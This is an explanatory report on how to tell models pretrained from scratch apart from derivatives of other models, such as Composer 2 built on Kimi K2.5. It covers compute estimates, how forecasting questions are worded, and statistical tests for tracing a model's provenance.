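# Distinguishing original model development from fine-tuning when judging frontier progress

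## How models are built and how one is made from another

In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2 and reported scores close to those of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Users soon spotted references to a different model, and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Part of the training behind Composer 2 had therefore taken place at Moonshot, although the release had made Cursor look like a new frontier developer.

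A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters, and anyone who copies the file has copied the model. A developer can train a new model from scratch, starting with random weights, or take existing weights and train them further. In the broad sense, fine-tuning is any such further training. The model that supplies the starting weights is the parent, the result is a derivative, and the chain of parents is the lineage. Composer 2 has at least two ancestors, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2, because Moonshot built K2.5 on its own earlier model, K2.

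### From random numbers to a released model

Training begins with pretraining. The developer fills the weights with random values and feeds in text, cut into fragments called tokens, each about the length of a short word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes one such run. Engineers drew most of the starting weights from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, then trained the model on 30 trillion tokens of code, web pages, books and papers using 8,192 Nvidia processors. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue a text but has had no training in how to behave towards a user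 or carry out a long task.

Continued pretraining uses the same prediction task as pretraining but shifts the data, usually towards mathematics, code and long documents. Laboratories tend to call it mid-training when they apply it to their own base model. Microsoft AI trained its model on another 3.55 trillion tokens this way, raising the share of science and mathematics to 35% and increasing the length of text the model can handle from about 16,000 tokens to about 262,000.

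Mid-training has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than the phase before and more than the phase after. *OctoThinker* (2025) also includes changes to the model's architecture, and repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Later phases do not always use less data. According to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which had already processed 15 trillion tokens of text, on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. Moonshot calls this additional training pretraining too. Because a stage's name is a poor guide to its size, an assessor does better to ask for token counts.

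Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. Many developers add preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers where one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding model, each attempt is a whole work session. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling a programming task, letting the model try it several times in an environment that imitates the real editor, and updating the weights according to the quality of the solutions.

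The order and content of the stages vary. Reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 began with a model that had not been trained on written-out reasoning. By contrast, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models built at the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the mid-training data, so the base model already had some of what post-training normally supplies. Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, argued at the AI Engineer World's Fair (2026) that pretraining should be designed around the reinforcement learning that will follow. A base model of 2026 may therefore be much less "raw" than the word suggests.

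The Olmo 3 report also gives a training timetable, which few reports do. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, about 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. After the release, Ettinger and colleagues continued the best reinforcement-learning run for 21 more days on 224 processors and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, which has the same base model. The extension took about 113,000 processor-hours, compared with roughly 977,000 for the initial pretraining phase. These proportions are for one fairly small model from 2025 and will be different for a company with a larger reinforcement-learning budget.

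The last step is release. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download, run and modify. Ettinger and colleagues reserve "fully open" for releases that also include the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Companies often say "open-source" when they mean open-weight, as Kimi Team do. Even an open-weight release may omit the base model, which is why the European Open Source AI Index, a public database of model transparency, lists base-model weights and end-user weights separately. Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its "base model" in the loose sense of a starting point, but "parent" is a safer word because the checkpoint Moonshot published had already gone through post-training.

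### Ways of deriving one model from another

There is no agreed point at which a derivative becomes a new model. Blankvoort (2025) writes that choosing entries for the European index involves weighing how distinct one model is from another, which is a matter of degree. The relationships below are ordered roughly from closest to most distant.

**The same weights in different settings.** A company can put stricter or looser safety filters around a model, change its standing instructions, or let it think longer before it answers. None of this involves training, so the weights stay the same. Scores can still change, since extra thinking time often helps on hard problems. Two entries on a price list may also be the same model. Cursor sells a faster Composer 2 at three times the standard price and claims it is equally intelligent, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding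 model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026).

In **light fine-tuning**, the developer trains the parent model briefly on a modest set of examples, often with a method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The derivative keeps the parent's architecture and nearly all of its knowledge and skill, and usually gains a style, a format or competence in a narrow field. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, adjusts its estimates for such models by counting the trainable weights plus an allowance for the frozen ones, which are still used in the computation.

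**Heavy continued pretraining with reinforcement learning** produced Composer 2 and turned Kimi K2 into Kimi K2.5. The developer may update every weight, sometimes with as much data as was used to train the parent. The derivative still starts with what the parent learned in training, and it normally keeps the parent's architecture. Some parts can be new. Cursor, for example, trained extra prediction layers from random weights to make the finished model respond faster.

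**Pruning, merging and upcycling.** Pruning removes layers or other parts of a model and then retrains what is left, so the derivative inherits the surviving weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape, most simply by averaging them, and the result inherits from all of them. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran two mid-training runs in parallel and merged the resulting models. Upcycling enlarges an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, a design with many sub-networks of which only a few process any given token. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) does this while resetting some of the weights to random values, so only those weights are trained "from scratch".

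A model can reuse a single component from another model. Kimi K2.5 reads images using an image encoder, a network that converts pictures into a form the language model can process. Kimi Team started that encoder from SigLIP-SO-400M, a published encoder with around 400 million weights, and trained it further. The encoder holds less than a thousandth of Kimi K2.5's 1.04 trillion weights, and the model's language ability did not come from SigLIP.

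In **distillation**, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another. This doesn't require transferring weights. The student inherits behaviour, which can include skills that its developer never taught it by other means. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the company used distillation to train both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of its open Gemma 3 models. A model can be both trained from scratch and distilled, so Microsoft AI claims separately that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch and that it did so without distillation from other companies' models.

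MAI-Thinking-1 combines published designs from three competitors with weights that Microsoft AI says it trained from scratch. Its attention pattern follows Google's Gemma 3, with five layers that attend only to nearby text for each layer that attends to all of it. Its experts use a compressed layout from Nvidia. Its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, is OpenAI's.

So "from scratch" describes only a model's starting weights, and its developer may still have borrowed a good deal. The phrase is also used more loosely, which can mislead. Microsoft AI writes that its reinforcement learning also "starts from scratch", meaning that the model had no earlier examples of reasoning to copy. But that stage started from the company's own base model, which had already been trained on more than 33 trillion tokens.

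### Estimating the size of a training run

The usual measure of a training run is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), and the standard estimate for pretraining is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The six is the number of operations per active weight needed to train on one token. Processing the token, called the forward pass, takes one multiplication and one addition for each active weight, or 2N operations in total. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses the same figure for mixture-of-experts models. Learning from the token requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations. *MoRE* (2026) divides these into 2 operations per weight to carry the error signal back through the network and 2 to work out how the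 weight should change.

Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and saw 15 trillion tokens in pretraining:

C = 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Kimi K2.5's inherited compute is about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the further 15 trillion tokens of training added about the same amount, leaving aside the image encoder and some later long-document training.

It is easy to mistakenly put a model's total number of weights into the formula instead of the number used for each token. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for any one token, so using the total overstates the compute by a factor of about 32. It is also easy to forget that D should include every repetition of the training text. Microsoft AI trained on about 300 billion tokens of mathematics an average of 5.28 times each, so they contribute 1.6 trillion to D.

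The formula is an approximation. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) calls the factor of six a widely adopted heuristic and separately counts the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. The formula fits reinforcement learning poorly because the model also uses compute to generate the attempts it learns from.

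### The capability frontier and the compute frontier

"Frontier" has two meanings in discussions of AI progress. The capability frontier is the best measured performance at a given date, on one task or across many. The compute frontier consists of the largest training runs at that date. A large training run does not always produce a large model. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts the classic recommendation of about 20 training tokens per parameter with the recent practice of using hundreds or thousands, which developers choose because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

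*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how, for some years, more pretraining compute brought more capability, predictably enough that regulators could follow the leading developers by tracking chips and energy. Caputo uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the highest capability a developer can reach by scaling up pretraining alone, and warns that companies were already finding gains elsewhere, above all in models that reason at length before they answer. Part of the evidence was press reports of disappointing pretraining runs, which other observers disputed at the time, and laboratories have continued pretraining. But even if pretraining hasn't stalled, the size of a model's pretraining run is no longer a reliable sign of who leads once later training or longer reasoning can raise the model's scores.

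A forecaster who ignores lineage will get specific numbers wrong. Composer 2, which Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, adds nothing to a count of the companies that will be able to train a frontier model from scratch next year. It is good evidence of how quickly a company can build on someone else's model, because Cursor released it about six weeks after the date on Moonshot's report for Kimi K2.5. Lineage also matters when plotting capability against compute. Counting only Cursor's own training makes Cursor look implausibly efficient, but counting the whole lineage and then adding up the industry's total includes Moonshot's run twice. A new pretraining run needs chips, money and data on a large scale, whereas a derivative needs a parent model that somebody is willing to share. The derivative's maker may also be bound by the parent's licence and limited to what the parent's developer chose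 to disclose, a constraint that Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* takes into account when it scores such models. Forecasters should still track derivatives, because leaving them out can mean missing the date on which a capability first became available.

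## Deciding which claim about the frontier is being judged

Composer 2 may have improved on Kimi K2.5 even though it gave no evidence of whether Cursor could pretrain a model. An assessor therefore has to distinguish claims about who has the most capable model now, which organisations can produce a competitive base model themselves, and who contributed the latest gain.

People often conflate these claims. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) defines frontier models as the most capable of their time, accepts training compute as a workable proxy, and names seven models, each from a different company. A ranking by score alone might well place two models from one company above another company's best. A list of companies able to pretrain models would need evidence about training, which scores don't provide.

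### What to count, and on what evidence

A claim about the most capable model should concern a single model in a stated setting, on a stated test and date, and rest on a comparison under equal conditions. A derivative counts in full, because its users get the same answers whoever paid for the pretraining. The claim should also state whether restricted models qualify, since Sexton mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting their latest models to selected organisations because of the models' hacking ability.

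When the claim is about the ability to produce a base model, the count should be of organisations, each counted once. An organisation qualifies if it has pretrained a model whose finished version is competitive, as defined by a threshold such as a maximum distance from the leading score. That finished version can be a derivative of the organisation's own base model, but not of another company's. The best evidence is a technical report giving token counts and hardware. Failing this test doesn't show that an organisation lacks the ability, since a company with plenty of chips may fine-tune someone else's model simply because it is cheaper.

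Chips and benchmark scores are both useful for finding candidates. To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, reviewed releases from seven developers known to have enough hardware, including Google, xAI and ByteDance. It then looked for lesser-known developers whose models scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weaker models known to exceed that threshold. A model derived from another developer's work can score this well because of the compute used to train the original, so an assessor has to check its lineage before listing its maker among the developers capable of pretraining such models.

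A claim about the latest gain concerns the improvement between two models on the same test. A derivative model earns credit for what it adds to its parent, so the evidence has to include the parent's score. Lineage alone doesn't settle who deserves the credit, because laboratories can adopt each other's ideas without using each other's weights. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories released their own within months, and Epoch AI notes that some used several times less training compute. These laboratories may have used entirely separate base models and still owed the advance to OpenAI's demonstration that it could be done.

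### Ten releases from three base models

In an invented top ten, organisations A, B and C are in country P and pretrain their own models. The other four organisations are in country Q and build on weights that A and B have published.

| Organisation | Country | Releases in the top ten | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | 2 | X (its own) |
| B | P | 2 | Y (its own) |
| C | P | 1 | Z (its own) |
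| D | Q | 2 | X |
| E | Q | 1 | X |
| F | Q | 1 | X |
| G | Q | 1 | Y |

A plain count gives ten releases, seven organisations or three base models. It ignores how unevenly the releases are spread, and six of the ten rest on X. The effective number of sources corrects for this:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here p₁ to pₖ are each source's share of the releases. N equals k if all k sources have equal shares, and 1 if one source has all the releases. The sum of squares in the denominator is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration.

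Counting each release as its own source gives ten shares of 0.1, so the squares add up to 0.1 and N = 10. By organisation there are three shares of 0.2 and four of 0.1, the squares add up to 0.16, and N = 6.25. By base model the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

N = 1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 1 / 0.46 ≈ 2.2

So the same ten releases represent ten, six or about two sources, depending on what the assessor counts.

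If B's best release holds the record at 70, A's best scores 66, and D then releases a derivative of X that scores 72, D has the most capable model. Still, only A, B and C have a base model of their own. D also contributed the latest gain, which is 2 points when measured against the old record and 6 when measured against A's best release from the same base. Country Q now has the leading model, half the top ten and four of the seven organisations, but its organisations have not pretrained any model on the list.

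### What goes wrong in forecasts

If a forecaster fits a trend to the ten scores by release date, the usual error bars assume ten independent observations. But if X turned out unusually well, six of the points will be above the line for the same reason.

The effective number gives the exact loss of precision when each score's deviation from the trend depends only on its base model and these deviations are independent across base models with variance σ². The average deviation of the ten releases then has variance 0.46σ², compared with 0.1σ² for ten independent releases, so the error bar on the average should be about 2.1 times as wide.

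A fair objection is that post-training differs between derivatives, so two models built on X are not copies of each other. Let ρ be the correlation between two releases that share a base. For n releases, the effective number becomes

N = 1 / [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ × (p₁² + … + pₖ²)]

This gives ten when ρ = 0, about 3.6 when ρ = 0.5 and 2.2 when ρ = 1. The formula can also overstate the amount of independent evidence, because it treats different base models as independent even though their developers may have used the same web text, the same published designs or outputs from the same teacher model.

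The forecaster can group the points by base model when estimating the error, but three groups are too few for a precise estimate, so a realistic interval will be wide. Derivatives' scores, such as D's 72, still belong in any trend of the best available performance. The forecaster also needs to watch for bursts of derivatives. One popular open-weight release can lead to many within weeks, which looks on a chart as if the whole field had suddenly accelerated.

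A count of capable developers can also depend on whether a few of them keep publishing weights. If A stops, D, E and F keep their copies of X but have no successor to build on. As X ages, the list of seven shrinks to A, B, C and G. If B stops publishing too, only A, B and C are left, the three organisations that had shown they could pretrain. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, many Chinese laboratories initially built on Meta's open-weight Llama models and their architecture, which put them in D's position. A 2023 forecast that counted them all as independent competitors would have depended on Meta's decisions.

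The opposite error is to assume that developers who build on other companies' models will always do so. Many Chinese developers relied on Llama, but dismissing them all for that reason would have meant overlooking DeepSeek, which trained its own base model and was near the top of a leading leaderboard by January 2025.

The last error is to credit the wrong firm or country. The leaderboard doesn't show whether country P's restrictions on chip exports are holding back pretraining in country Q, because Q's developers hadn't needed the chips for pretraining. P's government could misread it as evidence that the restrictions had failed.

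### How forecasting platforms word the matter

Most questions about who is ahead rely on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes between pairs of answers, and credit whichever organisation the leaderboard lists. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…* (2024), a question about Chinese organisations reaching the top three, counted an organisation as Chinese if it had its headquarters in mainland China, did most of its language-model work there, or was at least half Chinese-owned. The place where a company developed the particular model mattered only if the company was a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary, and the question did not mention whose weights the model started from.

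This turned out not to matter, because DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3 model. R1 reached third place in January 2025, against a final crowd forecast of 30%. But a Chinese fine-tune of Llama in third place would also have resolved the question as "Yes".

Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first as of…* (2024) works the same way. Its organisers set two tie-breaks and specified which table to use when the leaderboard's website changed, but they did not address derivatives. The crowd gave Google a 93% chance, and Google did rank first. A market rule reproduced by Struct names eleven Chinese companies, including Moonshot, and excludes companies based elsewhere. An American fine-tune of Moonshot's weights would therefore not count as Chinese, however much of its ability came from Moonshot. The rule also specifies scores with "style control" off,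 meaning they are not adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

Metaculus, another forecasting platform, has tried other wordings. Members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, were to judge *On December 31st, 2024, which organization will have the most intelligent publicly…*. They could take lineage into account, but the question doesn't require it. *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Anthropic…* (2025), which resolved "Yes", applies the nationality in its title to the model rather than its maker, so "a Chinese model" could describe an American fine-tune of Chinese weights or a Chinese fine-tune of American ones.

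Questions about compute are harder because they need a rule for how to treat compute that someone else used. The clearest case is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model at…* (2025), which has a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP and a deadline of the end of May 2027. RAND's organisers use the developer's own statement if there is one and otherwise Epoch AI's estimate, even if Epoch AI marks it as speculative. The title refers to an entity that trains a model, which suggests the entity's own compute, but the resolution criteria require only that a model has had 10²⁷ FLOP of training.

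An American company might publish a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which a French company then fine-tunes with another 10²² FLOP. On the first reading, the French company has done about a hundred-thousandth of the required training. On the second, the non-American half of the question could resolve "Yes".

RAND's instructions classify a model in Epoch AI's table as American if its only listed country is the United States, and as non-American if the United States isn't listed at all. Taken literally, these rules would leave a model built jointly by an American and a French organisation out of both lists.

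Other questions count by place or by training run. A market on Mantic depends on credible media reports of a run "in China" above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run by a Chinese company on processors rented abroad would not qualify. Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large…* (2022) is about training runs, which avoids much of the ambiguity over inherited compute because a run has its own compute whatever model it started from. The ambiguity is worse when a question compares two models' compute. A question alongside Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained…* (2024) concerns the difference in FLOP, in 2030, between the largest models of non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries. If inherited compute counts, a single fine-tune of the world's largest open-weight model could reduce that difference to almost nothing.

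One prediction market does define fine-tuning. Its author writes, on a page that Mantic reproduces, that "Fine-tuning includes all RL training". The definition also covers training on synthetic data and supervised training kept separate from a broad general dataset. The author expects to resolve the market as ambiguous if every leading model mixes instructions or reinforcement learning into its initial training, which was a sensible precaution given what Olmo 3's mid-training contained.

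### How projections count models

Published projections are more explicit about how they count derivatives. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts distinct training runs and leaves out post-trained variants, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model. In its median scenario, the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP rises from about 10 by 2026 to 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

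Epoch AI excludes post-trained variants because they are numerous and hard to track. It concedes that some may be significant in their own right and that some policy frameworks may count more broadly. The rule suits DeepSeek-R1 but fits Kimi K2.5 less well, because K2.5's added training was about as large as K2's pretraining. Whether K2.5 is a second distinct run or a variant of K2 is a matter of judgement.

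Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶, both with 90% confidence. They expect each year to add more models than the year before. Their forecast doesn't account for modified versions of existing models, so they acknowledge it may be too low.

The forecast of "over 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030" counts training runs, and one company can carry out several in a year, so it does not imply 200 companies at the frontier. Epoch AI also expects 10²⁶ FLOP to be an average amount of compute for a notable model by 2030. In its median scenario, 11 models that year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, compared with 3 in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one. The figure of 11 is a better guide to the size of the compute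 frontier, though it also counts models rather than organisations.

The definition of the frontier can also change. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute when released, whereas an earlier Epoch AI page used the top 5. Switching definitions could make a chart of frontier models per year jump even if no new models had been trained. Because both definitions rank models by compute, a derivative with the highest score of any model could miss the list if only its added compute is counted.

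### A question that settles the point

The wording below adapts RAND's 2024 question to the claim about base models. Under this wording, a model counts only if the same organisation pretrained and released it.

> Will a Chinese organisation have a model ranked 1 to 3 on the overall Text Arena leaderboard at 12:00 UTC on 31 December 2027, counting only models that the organisation itself pretrained? A Chinese organisation is one headquartered in mainland China. An organisation pretrained a model if it, or a company it owned at the time, trained the model's weights from random values. Any amount of later training by the same organisation is allowed. A model does not count if at least 1% of its weights come from another organisation's model or were made by training, pruning, merging or enlarging that model. Training on another model's outputs is allowed. The judges will rely on the developer's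 public statements and any contrary evidence that appears by 31 March 2028. If neither shows who pretrained a model, the model does not count.

DeepSeek-R1 would have passed this test in 2025. Kimi K2.5 would meet the lineage requirement, because Moonshot developed its parent model and the borrowed image encoder makes up far less than 1% of the weights. Composer 2 would not count for either Cursor or Moonshot, and a Chinese fine-tune of Llama would fail even if it ranked first. The test includes a three-month wait because a developer may not name the parent model at release, as happened with Composer 2.

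The 1% limit is arbitrary, and a closed laboratory could still mislead the judges. The final sentence also penalises developers that disclose nothing, so the question could resolve "No" when the true answer is "Yes". Organisers who dislike this could have a panel decide on the balance of evidence, but the resolution would be less predictable. For a question about compute, they would also need to state that only operations in the named organisation's own training runs count towards the threshold.

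It would help to also ask the question without the lineage condition. Any outcome that satisfies the strict version, which includes the condition, also satisfies the loose one, so the loose version should get at least as high a probability. If forecasters gave 60% to the loose version and 45% to the strict one, the 15-point difference would be their estimate of the chance that Chinese organisations reach the top three only with models that fail the lineage test, either because the models started from someone else's weights or because nobody could establish where the weights came from.

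## Tracing what a model was built from

To judge whether a model is original or fine-tuned, an assessor has to find out whose weights it started from. The easiest evidence to check is whatever the developer has written about the model, followed by the parent model named on its download page and the configuration and tokenizer files that accompany the weights. An assessor can read all of this in about an hour, and it often settles the matter. Statistical tests need programming, computing time and sometimes data that only the developer has, so they are mainly worth running when the developer says nothing or somebody disputes its account.

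### What the documents and files reveal

A developer's admission that it built on a parent model is good evidence because the developer gives up some credit by making it. Once Cursor had confirmed Composer 2's parent, for example, nobody needed to test the model to identify it. A claim to have trained from scratch deserves less trust because the developer gains credit from it, though a detailed technical report at least gives outsiders something to check.

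Licences can also help identify a parent model. Meta's terms require companies that use its models in a product to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3", as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues note in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). A missing notice is only weak evidence that a model is original, since a company that wants to hide a parent model is unlikely to comply with its licence.

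Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open-weight models, has a metadata field called "base_model" in which uploaders can name the parent model that theirs was built from. The field is optional and nobody verifies the entries. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of model repositories on the site at 2.9 million in July 2026, and cites an earlier survey in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. An entry therefore counts as the uploader's admission that the model was built from another, but a blank field is not evidence that the model is original.

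The configuration file lists the number of layers, their width, the vocabulary size and usually the name of the architecture. If these match another model's, that model may be the parent, but the match isn't proof. OpenLLaMA has the same shape as Meta's Llama, for example, but its developers trained it independently. A model with a different shape may still be derived from another, because pruning and upcycling change the shape. Tokenizers are just as ambiguous, since a developer can use another model's tokenizer without its weights, as Microsoft AI did with OpenAI's, or keep the parent's weights and replace its tokenizer.

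Files sometimes contain leftovers such as an old model name or a copyright notice, and a model identifier revealed what Composer 2 was built from. A leftover shows that the developer reused something, but possibly only code.

Where documents and files weren't enough, volunteers have compared models by hand. In June 2024, it emerged that Llama3-V was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. That September, volunteers examined the weights of Reflection-70B, marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune, and found that the claims about it did not hold up. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, each investigation depended on someone with the right skills happening to spend a weekend on it.

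### Comparing the weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary. If an engineer shuffles them and moves their connections along with them, the model gives the same outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect two models that started from separate random weights to have similar units in the same positions. In a fine-tuned model, the unit in each position still recognisably resembles the parent's unit in that position.

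Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a formal test. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to refute, is that the two models started from independent random weights. Models trained on the same data count as independent under this definition, and so do a teacher and a student in distillation if no weights passed between them. The main version of the test has five steps:

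1. Take the same weight matrix from the same layer of each model, with one row per hidden unit.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every row of the first matrix and every row of the second. It is 1 when two rows point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.
3. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Measure how well the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation.
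5. Convert the correlation into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, and combine the p-values from all layers.

The correlation in step 4 is

r = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₕ²) / [h(h² − 1)]

where h is the number of hidden units and each d is the difference between a unit's position in the first model and its partner's position in the second. If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, all the differences are zero and r = 1. For independent models, r varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(h − 1). The layers of Llama 3.1-8B have 14,336 hidden units of this kind, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.008, so even a weak correlation of 0.1 would be twelve standard deviations away from chance.

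Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the test identified all 69. The results for some of the pairs that include Llama 2 itself show why they compared weights and not outputs:

| Model compared with Llama 2 | Related? | Difference in outputs (log scale) | p-value from weights |
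|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Yes | −10.62 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

A higher number in the third column means that the two models' predictions differ more. Code Llama and Llemma both descend from Llama 2, yet their outputs differ more from Llama 2's than those of the original Llama or Amber, which do not descend from it. The p-values completely separate the models that descend from Llama 2 from those that don't. Llemma is a mathematics model made from Code Llama, and it includes 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. The test also linked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral.

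In theory, the test's p-value is valid whatever data the models trained on, so shared training data should not by itself make two models look related. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, starting from different random weights and using the data in a different order. They compared the models at four points, up to 18 billion tokens, and found no sign of a false positive. The run was short by current standards, but the p-values showed no downward trend.

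Someone can deliberately disguise a model's origin by shuffling its hidden units after fine-tuning, which defeats the test without changing the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that pairs the two models' units twice and checks whether the pairings agree. Each pairing uses a different set of activations, but a shuffle must rearrange both sets in the same way. This version still detected Vicuna's descent from Llama 2 after they replaced individual blocks of the model with wider ones trained from random weights. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 pairs of independent models its output behaved much like a true p-value.

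The second version also works on models of different shapes and can find which parts two models share. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the test showed which layers Meta had probably kept. This matters for a rule like the 1% limit proposed earlier, which depends on how much of a model came from elsewhere.

Neither version of the independence test shows whether one model was derived from the other or both were fine-tuned from the same base model. Both kinds of pair fail the test, so the assessor needs release dates or documents to work out which model came first.

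Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA makes weight comparison much easier. It downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes, compares four kinds of statistics with those of 37 known base models, and reports a probability of descent. It identified the right parent for all 13 models with documented parents. The highest score among 107 unrelated pairs was 0.66, below the reporting threshold of 0.90. Bin Adil and Aamir built both the tool and the benchmark, and they say the perfect result should be read as "no errors at this scale". The tool missed the parent of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had enlarged a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Bin Adil and Aamir had expected this failure and left the model out of the benchmark results.

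modelDNA can estimate the weight of each parent in a merged model if the user supplies a list of likely parents. The published recipe for Monarch-7B gives its three parents weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For another model, whose true parent was missing from the list, the tool spread the weight over more distant ancestors.

The perfect score reported in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) needs the same caution. Its method assigned all 76 derivatives to the right one of six base families, but the right family was always on the list. An assessor may be looking at a model whose parent nobody has considered, or one that has no parent. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) looks for traces of a model's initial random weights. It reports that scores for related and unrelated models overlap, and that building a reliable baseline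 for unrelated models takes substantial resources.

### Comparing the outputs

Outsiders can't compare weights when a developer keeps them on its own servers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test that requires only sending prompts. It relies on the tendency of a fine-tuned model to produce many of the same outputs as its parent.

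The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and the candidate parent, avoiding prompts with an obvious continuation, and records the first token of each answer. The similarity between the two models is the share of prompts on which their first tokens match. Unrelated models also match quite often, so the tester measures the suspect's similarity to control models that are definitely not its ancestors. The candidate passes the test only if its similarity to the suspect is significantly higher than that of every control.

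For each control, the comparison is a standard test of two proportions:

z = (μ − μ꜀) / √[2m(1 − m)/T]

Here μ is the suspect's agreement with the candidate, μ꜀ its agreement with the control, m the average of the two, and T the number of prompts. Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%. Then m = 0.375 and z = 4.0, and a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. With 300 prompts, the same percentages give z ≈ 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant. Each control adds another chance of error, so Nikolić and colleagues use stricter thresholds for most of the comparisons to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

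That 5% concerns only whether the suspect resembles the candidate more than it resembles the controls. The method assumes that this resemblance indicates descent, and only experiments can show how reliable that assumption is. Nikolić and colleagues tested it on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95%, meaning 5–10% of the parents the method named were wrong, and recall was 80–90%, meaning it missed 10–20% of the true relationships.

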